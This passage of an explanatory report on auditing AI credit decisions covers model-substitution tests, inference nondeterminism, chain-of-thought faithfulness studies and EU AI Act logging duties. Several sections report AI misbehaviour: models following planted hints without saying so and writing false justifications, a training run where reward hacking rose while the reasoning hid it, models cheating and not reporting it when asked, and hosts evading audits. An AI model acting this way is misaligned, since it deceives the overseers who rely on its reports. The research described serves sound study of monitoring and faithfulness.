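Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check this from the outside for less than a dollar per audit. They sent the same prompts to commercial services offering Meta's open-weights Llama models and to their own reference copies, collecting about ten answers per prompt from each. If a service runs the same model, its answers should differ from the reference answers only about as much as the reference answers differ from each other. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints (addresses through which customers use one particular model) failed the test. Some of the 11 gave answers further from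 those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have.

A provider can fail the test without having cheated, since it may have quantized the model, added a hidden watermark to its text or made a software error. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that could affect the answers. Liang co-founded one of these two, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and adds that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

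Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined services that sell cheap access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. They compared the services' answers to carefully chosen questions with the typical patterns of known models. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed this check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's service but only about 37% through the resellers. The endpoints came from just three resellers, so the results are weak evidence about the large cloud companies that banks normally use. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an endpoint that passes today may run a different model next week.

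Hosts can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only occasionally. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested detection when a host answers 10% of requests with another model. Honest hosts also differ, for example in temperature or hidden standing instructions. Once the researchers allowed for these differences, two older methods, including that of Gao and colleagues, never detected the substitution in batches of 200 short answers.

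The new method measures how unlikely each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for settings that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look unlikely. In 13 of 16 set-ups, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, but in one of the other three it never did. False alarms occurred in at most 6.9% of audits of any honest endpoint, and 200 requests cost less than 16 cents. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models.

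Even a perfect test of this kind gives evidence about a service as a whole, not about a single answer. An auditor who proves that a host replaced the model in 10% of requests still knows only that application 20417 had a 10% chance of being among them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest host might also recognise an audit by its unusual questions and answer those with the genuine model. The bank could make its audits harder to recognise by using realistic loan applications as test questions.

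Special hardware can provide evidence about a particular run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) discusses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can sign a statement about the software loaded into them. The bank could store this statement in each application's trace. The bank would have to trust the processor's maker, and the cloud host would have to offer the feature.

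### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

The obvious way to check a run is to repeat it. At temperature zero, a language model always chooses the most likely next token, so each repeat should produce the same text.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weights model. The researchers asked it 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

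The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a model performs billions of calculations for every token.

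The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up each sum. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in the applicant's case. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one typical calculation 1,000 times on the same data and got the same result each time, but the result changed with the size of the batch. The lab thus ruled out the cause many engineers had suspected, which was that parallel parts of the processor may finish in a different order each time.

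Most of these differences are too small to affect the text. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can decide between them, and every later token then builds on different words. In the Feynman example the first difference was harmless, because Queens is part of New York City, but some differences change the answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which changing only the load on the server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. A borderline loan applicant could get a different recommendation because more people were using the server at the time.

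Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

### Exact replay in 2026

Since then, exact replay has become much easier. Two popular open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes meant to give the same output for the same request every time. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation, vLLM's mode works on many processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

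In January, *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could reduce the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this was why people used such modes mostly for debugging and verification. In August, *CoRun* (2026) introduced a method that pads the work to fixed sizes so that the faster standard calculations become repeatable. It processed 15% to 324% more text in the same time than Thinking Machines Lab's approach. In November, Xin and colleagues introduced a system that fixes only the few values through which the batch influences the calculation. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes.

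The built-in deterministic modes also don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang on two small models. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four gave identical results in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four showed differences in every type of test, and one vLLM configuration gave identical results in only 193 of 296 comparisons where only the batch had changed. The tests compared next-token scores bit for bit, so many of these differences would not have changed a word of the output. The paper's own program, also called Vosti, comes with a computer-checked proof and gave identical results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

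Exact replay also requires the same weights, the same version of the serving software, and the same type and number of processors. The trace of application 20417 records the temperature and the starting number for the random choices, but not the processors or the serving software, so the bank should add them. Without those details, an auditor may use different equipment, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even a correct run may then fail to match. For some purposes, no mismatch is acceptable. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that verifies results by comparing independent reruns, and warns that one wrong bit would make it impossible to tell honest disagreement from cheating.

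### Checking a run without an exact match

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that tolerates rounding differences. It uses the way serving software typically makes random choices. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

An auditor can recreate the random numbers from the starting number in the trace. The auditor then runs the model on the recorded text and checks whether it would have picked each recorded token. After a mismatch, the check continues from the recorded text, so an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons the way it would in an ordinary rerun. For each mismatch, the auditor calculates how far the recorded token's total fell below the highest total. Rounding mostly causes small shortfalls, while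 a different model causes larger or more frequent ones.

When the host was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could distinguish a heavily quantized copy from the original almost perfectly. A loan recommendation with reasons might well be that long, so this check could work for a single decision. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so an auditor would have to combine several cases.

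The method can also catch honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A log with the correct model name would not have revealed the bug.

If the host also saves a compressed sample of the model's activations, an auditor can spot heavy quantization from just two tokens. But the sample doesn't prove that the model wrote the recommendation, because a dishonest host could write it by hand, run the genuine model on that text and save the matching activations.

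The strongest evidence would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a certain model produced an output, without revealing the model's weights. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 300-token recommendation would take just over nine days.

### What a replay can prove

An exact match proves that the recorded model, inputs and settings produce the recorded output, but not that the bank used those inputs on 9 June. A dishonest bank could put version 7 of the policy into the record, run the model until it recommended refusal, and save that run with its starting number. The forged record would replay exactly, but it wouldn't match a hash lodged on the day of the decision. The bank therefore needs both a lodged hash and the means to replay a case.

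Without exact replay, an auditor can run the case many times with different starting numbers and count the results. If the model recommends refusal in 930 of 1,000 runs, refusal is the normal result for this text and the record is believable. If it recommends refusal in only 3, the record may still be genuine, but the bank will find it hard to defend a refusal that almost no other run produced.

If none of the 1,000 runs ends in refusal, the true refusal rate is probably below 0.3%, because a rate that high would give only about a 5% chance of seeing no refusals. In that case, either the refusal on 9 June was a very rare event, or the record is wrong about the text, the model or the settings.

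The same counting can show how much the expired policy mattered. Suppose refusals fall from 930 to 210 when the current limit of 40% replaces the old one. Then at most 210 of the 930 refusals would have happened anyway, and at least 720 (77%) depended on the old limit. If the replay conditions match the original ones, there is at least a 77% chance that the applicant's refusal depended on it. That makes it more likely than not that the old limit caused the model's recommendation. More runs cannot make this certain, because they measure how often the model refuses, not how chance affected the result on 9 June.

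### What full tracing costs

The text of a loan decision takes up little space, but companies may object that keeping everything else as well is too expensive. Take a bank that decides 4,000 applications a day, with 100 kilobytes of text per trace and another 5 megabytes for scans of the applicant's papers:

- Text: 4,000 × 100 kilobytes = 400 megabytes a day, or 146 gigabytes a year.
- Scans: 4,000 × 5 megabytes = 20 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year.

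At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing one year's records costs about $1,800 a year. The bank handles 1.46 million applications a year, so storing the record of each one costs about an eighth of a cent a year. The scans account for 98% of the cost, and the bank probably stores them already.

The hash chain adds little processing time. At AuditWeave's measured speed, recording 15 events per application takes about a third of a millisecond. Checking a full year's chain of 21.9 million events would take under five minutes.

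An agent can produce far more data. If it takes 200 steps and the software saves the entire 100-kilobyte text at each one, a single trace takes up 20 megabytes, and the bank needs 29 terabytes a year for text alone. Most of that text is repeated, so the software can store each document once and refer to it by its hash, which lets thousands of traces share one copy of the lending policy.

Replaying old decisions is a larger expense, because somebody has to keep the old weights and serving software working. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes per version, which is cheap to store, but the processors that ran it will eventually stop being sold. After that, auditors will have to rely on methods that tolerate rounding differences. Ojewale and colleagues add that a busy system can generate millions of records, which are of little use without good search tools.

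The objection is much stronger for a payment network that checks 5,000 transactions a second. At 100 kilobytes each, full traces would take up 43 terabytes a day, so the network might keep them only for the transactions it blocks and a random sample of the rest.

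## Whether a system can be asked for its reasons

A replay can confirm that the bank's system would refuse application 20417 again, but the applicant would probably rather ask the system why it refused. The bank could easily offer this by putting a chat window on its website, letting the model answer questions about the refusal, and protecting every answer with a hash chain. The answers would be fluent, quick and unaltered, but they might have nothing to do with what caused the refusal.

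### Four conditions for a useful answer

A system has interrogable reasoning if people can question it about one decision and check the answers against its behaviour. The term is not yet standard, and most researchers study only one part of the problem at a time. The answers have to meet four conditions:

1. They concern this decision. A remark that the system weighs income, debts and employment would fit every applicant.
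2. They are faithful, meaning that they report what in fact produced the output.
3. They survive follow-up questions. If the applicant asks which paper showed the unstable employment, the system should identify it, and it shouldn't switch to a different reason under pressure.
4. They predict what the system does when the facts change. If employment decided the case, the same application with a longer employment history should usually get a different recommendation.

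A convincing answer may meet none of these. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, or whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, and from utility, or whether it helps them reach their goals. "Unstable employment" is very plausible because banks do refuse people for it, which also makes people less likely to check whether it was the reason.

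Even the first condition is hard to meet, because a language model has no memory of what it did on 9 June. When the applicant asks a question in July, the software starts the model afresh, and the activations from the original run are gone. If the software doesn't supply the recorded text, the model can only guess. With the complete trace, it still has to infer the reasons for the decision from the record.

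The reasoning the model wrote before its recommendation is better evidence because it could have influenced the recommendation. Most research on faithfulness therefore focuses on this text.

### Experiments with planted hints

To check whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers have to know what influenced the answer, and normally they don't. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added a known influence to the prompt. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example before the question was (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and their written reasons did not mention the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

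Later experiments mostly follow the same steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to D. The hint might be a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the answer changes to D, treat the hint as the cause. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so a few of these cases will be mistakes.
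4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before answering. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six types of hint, including the model's own earlier answer, grading code that seemed to have leaked, and a note giving an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

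The researchers also rewarded models in training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. According to Exame (2026), they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often but still follow some.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weights models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and models acknowledged following their own earlier answer in 35.5% of cases and following the professor in 53.9%.

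### How the scoring changes the result

It would be tempting to conclude from these figures that models became much more faithful between 2025 and 2026. A companion paper shows why that would be premature. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 changed answers in three ways:

| Scoring method | What it looks for | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
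| Keyword search | One of 38 set patterns that refer to the hint | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, then a vote by three language models | A reference to the hint, including ones the patterns miss | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | The hint serving as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The methods' results differed most when the hint came from a professor. Suppose the reasoning starts by noting that a professor favours D, continues with five paragraphs of chemistry and concludes that D is correct. It mentions the hint but presents the chemistry as the reason. Keyword search with the vote found acknowledgement in 97.3% of the professor cases, and Sonnet found it in 53.9%. In 883 cases only keyword search with the vote found it, compared with 2 where only Sonnet did.

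The rankings also changed with the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the vote (98.9%) and seventh under Sonnet (68.3%). The range from 39.7% to 89.9% comes from Sonnet alone, while the vote gives 37.1% to 98.9%. Young's two methods give 74.8% and 94.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues had reported 39%, but they also used different prompts and another version of the model.

A bank therefore shouldn't compare faithfulness rates from different studies when it chooses a model. But all three scoring methods found omissions in every model, and Seed-1.6-Flash scored below 40% under each. Even if a model scored 98.9%, an applicant couldn't tell from an explanation's text whether it was incomplete.

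### Influence without mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a more basic objection to the hint experiments. A model performs a huge number of calculations in parallel, and any readable account must omit most of them. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. The hint might have changed which facts the model wrote about, and those facts might have led to the answer.

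To test this, they measured two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the old reasoning and no hint. Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises this to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Inserting the new reasoning without the hint raises it from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. Much of the hint's influence then comes through the new reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint.

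In explanations that did not mention the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found that the hint had a clear indirect effect in all three of the small models they first tested. When the hint was an answer hidden in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the models wrote more of their reasoning to fit an answer they already had.

They also sampled many explanations per question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, it was close to 90%. That figure is less reassuring for the bank, which keeps only one explanation per application. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts would mention it would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but a single explanation would omit it 87% of the time.

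The objection is still sound as a point about measurement, and Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing mention does not by itself prove unfaithfulness. But it does little to help the applicant. The 35% limit might have led the model to describe the applicant's employment more harshly, and that description might then have led to the refusal. The written reason would have contributed to the refusal, but the applicant would still send in a new contract without learning about the expired policy.

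### When the answer depends on the written steps

Written reasoning can explain an answer only if the answer depends on it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested for this dependence using questions that a model had answered correctly. They put an error in one step of the model's reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. A wrong final answer suggested that the model had relied on the altered step.

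The results depended heavily on how hard the task was. In Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weights model, changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of attempts on school maths problems and 64.5% on harder multistep arithmetic. A Llama model showed the same general pattern. A third model, specially trained in reasoning, followed the planted errors less often.

All three models are small, so the exact figures may not apply to the bank's model, but the pattern is relevant to the loan case. Comparing 38% with 35% is easy, so a model could do it without relying on its written steps. Deciding whether three short contracts amount to stable employment is harder, and the model may rely on the steps more there. The explanation could then discuss employment at length because it was harder to judge, even though the debt limit had already decided the case.

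*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) studied 16 larger models by deleting one sentence of their reasoning at a time. With OpenAI's o4-mini, a deletion changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. With GPT-5.4, a deletion changed the answer 0.1% of the time on a task that involved judging whether film reviews were positive. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on maths problems was 94 percentage points higher when it wrote out its reasoning, yet deleting any one sentence changed only about 1% of its answers.

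A low score on this test doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. If an application contains two grounds that are each enough for refusal, deleting either one leaves the answer the same, even though both can be genuine reasons for it.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Training might fix unfaithful reasoning, but it can also make it worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

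Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

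Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement. If shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although Google analysed only a small run that was not part of any production model.

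Developers should therefore keep written reasoning out of whatever they reward or penalise, and judge the model by its results and actions. Google gives this example to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Likewise, if a bank trains a model further on its own cases and rewards reasons that customers rarely dispute, it will probably get reasons that are hard to dispute, whether or not they are true. Zaman and Srivastava point out the opposite risk, that a model rewarded for mentioning hints may learn to name factors that played no part.

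### How much of the reasoning people see

Even faithful reasoning is useful only to people who can see it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show outside users only a summary of what many of their recent models write before answering. An accurate summary can still omit the line that matters, such as a note that 38% exceeds 35%. The bank may therefore be unable to store the full reasoning in its trace, so it should ask about access before choosing a model.

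The final answer reveals less still. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and the answers of the 12 open-weights models. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, the words appeared as follows:

| Where the hint-related words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
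| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with such words appearing in its reasoning in 93% of 819 cases but in none of its answers. The search was crude, since words like "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons and the search can miss paraphrases. Still, the gap is so large that a bank that keeps only the recommendation and its stated reason is probably discarding the more informative text.

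More text doesn't always help the person or program checking it. Exame reports a British security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why or give the number of records. The reasoning may have made bad actions look justified. In other experiments, though, reading the reasoning helped reveal problems that the actions alone did not. A loan officer would be wise to check the figures and the policy before reading the model's argument.

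This kind of checking may also become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute and found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

### Follow-up questions

An applicant who doubts the bank's system could ask it more questions, but the early evidence is discouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked.

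Asking for a more careful explanation doesn't help much either. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but its answer still depended little on any one of them. Deleting a step changed the answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% under the ordinary instructions.

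Leading questions can produce misleading answers because models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. If the applicant asks "Wasn't it really my debts?", a yes proves nothing. The bank could ask the model neutral questions in several separate conversations and compare the answers. Contradictions would be a good reason to distrust all of the answers, but agreement would be weaker evidence that they are true, because a model can give the same plausible explanation every time even if it is false.

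Follow-up questions work much better when they are about facts in the record. Suppose the software gives the model the full trace and the applicant asks, "Which debt limit did the system retrieve, and from which version of the policy?" The model only has to find 35% and version 6 in the trace. Anyone can check that answer against the trace, and the answer exposes the mistake even if everything the model writes about its own reasons is wrong.

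### Changing one fact at a time

People can also check some claims about what would have happened. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures become visible only when people compare a model's responses to related inputs. The comparison can include the model's descriptions of itself. If a model predicts that it would refuse one request but not another, somebody can test the prediction by sending it both.

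The bank could ask its system whether it would still have recommended refusal under the current debt limit. If the model answers yes, because employment was the problem, it has made a prediction. To check it, an engineer can use a counterfactual test, which is a replay with one fact changed. Here is a fresh set of invented results, with 100 runs for each version of the text:

| Policy in the text | Employment in the text | Refusals in 100 runs |
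|---|---|---|
| Old, limit 35% | As recorded | 93 |
| Current, limit 40% | As recorded | 6 |
| Old, limit 35% | Longer | 92 |

The prediction is wrong, since the system refuses only 6 times out of 100 under the current policy. The stated reason, unstable employment, is also wrong. If unstable employment had been enough for a refusal by itself, refusals would have stayed high under the current policy. If a refusal had required both unstable employment and the old limit, longer employment would have reduced refusals, but they barely changed. At least 87 of the 93 refusals (94%) depended on the version of the policy.

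The difference of 87 refusals is too large to be due to chance. Chance could easily account for the difference of 1 between the first and last rows, because two sets of 100 runs on identical text would often differ by three or four. The results don't rule out an effect of employment of up to about 8 refusals in 100, and employment might also have caused some of the 6 refusals under the current policy.

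The engineer has to be careful about what changes. The applicant's employment may appear in a contract, on payslips and on the application form. If only the contract changes, the model may react to the contradiction between the documents. Replacing version 6 of the policy with version 7 may also change more than the limit, because version 7 might have more lenient rules for short contracts. Another 100 runs using version 6 with only the limit changed would separate the effect of the limit from the effect of any other differences between the versions.

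A larger problem is that somebody must think of the right fact to change. Twenty facts that can each take two values have 1,048,576 combinations, too many to test. Changing one fact at a time takes only 20 sets of runs, but it can miss a cause if another cause is enough to produce the same result. If the system had retrieved two documents that both gave the 35% limit, correcting only one might have made no difference. The trace shortens the search considerably because it lists the four passages that the system retrieved. An end date of 31 March on one of them is an obvious place to start.

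The test is also affordable. A 100-kilobyte text is roughly 25,000 tokens, so 300 runs use about 7.5 million tokens, which cost $15 at an assumed price of $2 per million. Testing all 1.46 million applications a year would cost almost $22 million, but the bank could easily afford to test every refusal that an applicant disputes.

A counterfactual test shows which facts the model's recommendation depended on but, unlike internal tracing, does not show how the model used them. This is usually enough for the applicant. However, the test covers only the recommendation, and officer 114 could in principle have refused the loan for their own reasons.

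Pres and colleagues want developers to train models so that their self-descriptions match their behaviour. Training can achieve this by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour, and the difference matters to a bank. If a system wrongly refuses anyone above 35%, training it to predict those refusals accurately makes it consistent but leaves the wrong policy in place.

### Letting a readable rule decide

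The bank needs all this testing because it lets a language model make the recommendation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that organisations should avoid the problem by using models people can read. If an explanation always agreed with the original model, the organisation could use the explanation as the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and the person affected can't tell which.

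Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data that fits in a table with meaningful columns. For example, a short list of rules that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and number of earlier offences is about as accurate as the much more complicated COMPAS.

Most of a loan application fits in such a table. The bank could let the language model extract a few facts from the applicant's papers, with the page on which it found each one, and let an ordinary program decide:

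1. If monthly debts divided by monthly income exceed the limit in the policy, refuse.
2. Otherwise, give points for time in the current job and for payment history, and approve applications that reach a fixed total.

With the expired policy, this program would also have refused the applicant, but the letter would have given the true reason, that a debt ratio of 38% exceeded the limit of 35%. An applicant who found the current limit of 40% on the bank's website could have quickly spotted the mistake. The first rule doesn't mention employment, so nobody would need 100 runs to find out whether longer employment would have helped.

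The language model can still get the facts wrong, but a person can check "employed since 3 November" against a contract much more easily than they can check why the model made a decision. The bank has to choose the facts carefully. A start date and a type of contract are safer than a rating of "employment stability" from 1 to 5, because if the program used that rating, the decision would still depend on an unexplained judgment by the model.

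Young describes a similar division of labour for reasoning in general, called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into program code and an ordinary program runs it. The code actually produces the answer, but the translation is as hard to explain as any other output. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into code.

A loan scorecard would treat a seasonal hotel worker as someone who keeps losing jobs. The bank could send unusual cases to a loan officer, who would have to give reasons, but this works only if the officer's reasons are better than the model's.

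### The comparison with human reasons

There is good evidence that people also make up reasons for their choices afterwards. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the position of the pair they chose.

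*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that it would be a double standard to demand much more explanation from a machine than from a person. People accept explanations from judges and officials in terms of aims, beliefs and evidence, without asking what happened in their brains. On this view, if "unstable employment" would be an acceptable reason from a loan officer, it should be acceptable from the bank's system.

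This is a fair reply to anyone who would ban a system until researchers can trace every calculation inside it. It is less convincing as a defence of the refusal letter. The applicant is asking only for the fact that decided the outcome, not for an account of the model's calculations, and an officer who had used an expired policy would owe them the same. Courts already hear appeals, and banks require second signatures, because human explanations are unreliable. If the model's explanations are unreliable too, that is a reason to check both.

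Unstable employment does not justify the refusal either, even if a reason can justify a decision without having caused it. A judge, for example, may reach a verdict by instinct and then write an opinion that justifies it, and a higher court reviews the opinion. The bank could defend its refusal in the same way, but the justification would commit it to treating similar cases alike. In the counterfactual test, the bank's system refused the same applicant with the same employment only 6 times out of 100 under the current policy, so the system does not normally treat this employment history as grounds for refusal.

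There are also practical reasons to expect more from the system than from officer 114. A hidden influence on a model can affect thousands of applications a day, while one officer's unconscious habit affects only the cases on one desk. The bank can also test the model's stated reasons by giving it the same file 100 times with a different policy in it each time, because the model starts afresh on every run. This test wouldn't work on the officer, who would remember the file from the first time.

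## What the law requires: logs, explanations and their limits

A bank can run a disputed application through its loan system repeatedly, but it has little reason to do so for a rejected applicant unless a law requires it. In the EU, the AI Act governs what high-risk systems must record, and data protection law gives people a right to information about automated decisions. US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

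### What the AI Act requires systems to record

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to give "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, by capturing events relevant to three tasks:

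1. spotting situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which somebody has substantially modified it;
2. helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market;
3. helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a police watch list. These logs must record at least when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

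A similar list for credit would have helped the loan applicant. The policy files that the bank's system searched correspond to the reference database, and officer 114 corresponds to the person who verified the match. But the biometric list doesn't include the model version, and it covers the input only when the system finds a match. If the system misses somebody it should have recognised, an investigator may have nothing to examine.

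Article 12 concerns what a system is able to record. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, which may mean a longer period. If only the six-month minimum applied, the bank could delete the log of a 9 June refusal on 9 December, so the log might no longer exist if the applicant complained in January.

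Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. The cloud host is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan system, so its records depend on its contract with the bank.

Logs are also of little use if nobody can find them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have policies on keeping records but often lack proof that the policies cover a particular AI system and that somebody knows how to retrieve its logs.

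Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where relevant, they also cover what the system can do to help explain its outputs, and how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The applicant has no right to see the instructions. Since the bank is both provider and deployer of its loan system, it would write them for its own staff.

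### Whether the logs must allow a decision to be reconstructed

Suppose the bank's system logs only "Application 20417, 9 June, 10:42, completed without errors, confirmed by officer 114." Nobody could find the expired policy from that entry, but it is hard to say whether logging so little would violate Article 12.

The bank could argue that it complies. The three tasks in Article 12 concern supervising a system, not answering a person who disputes a decision. The provider has to judge which events are relevant. The legislature also required particular fields for biometric systems, so it could have done the same for credit, but it did not.

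The applicant could reply that a credit system's purpose is to decide about individuals, so a level of traceability appropriate to that purpose must cover individual decisions. Wrongly refusing people credit can affect their fundamental rights, and the bank could hardly identify wrong refusals from a list of times and officer numbers. Under Article 86, deployers will also have to explain the main elements of a decision, which is difficult if the system never recorded them.

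The applicant has the stronger argument about the purpose of the logs, but the wording favors the bank. Article 12 probably requires a credit system to log more than this entry, but it is hard to read it as requiring the full text the model received to be kept, let alone everything needed for an exact replay.

The Commission may settle part of this through guidelines, though these do not bind courts. The 2026 amendments require it to issue guidelines on a group of articles that includes Article 12, and EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among the Commission's plans for 2026.

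### When the duties begin

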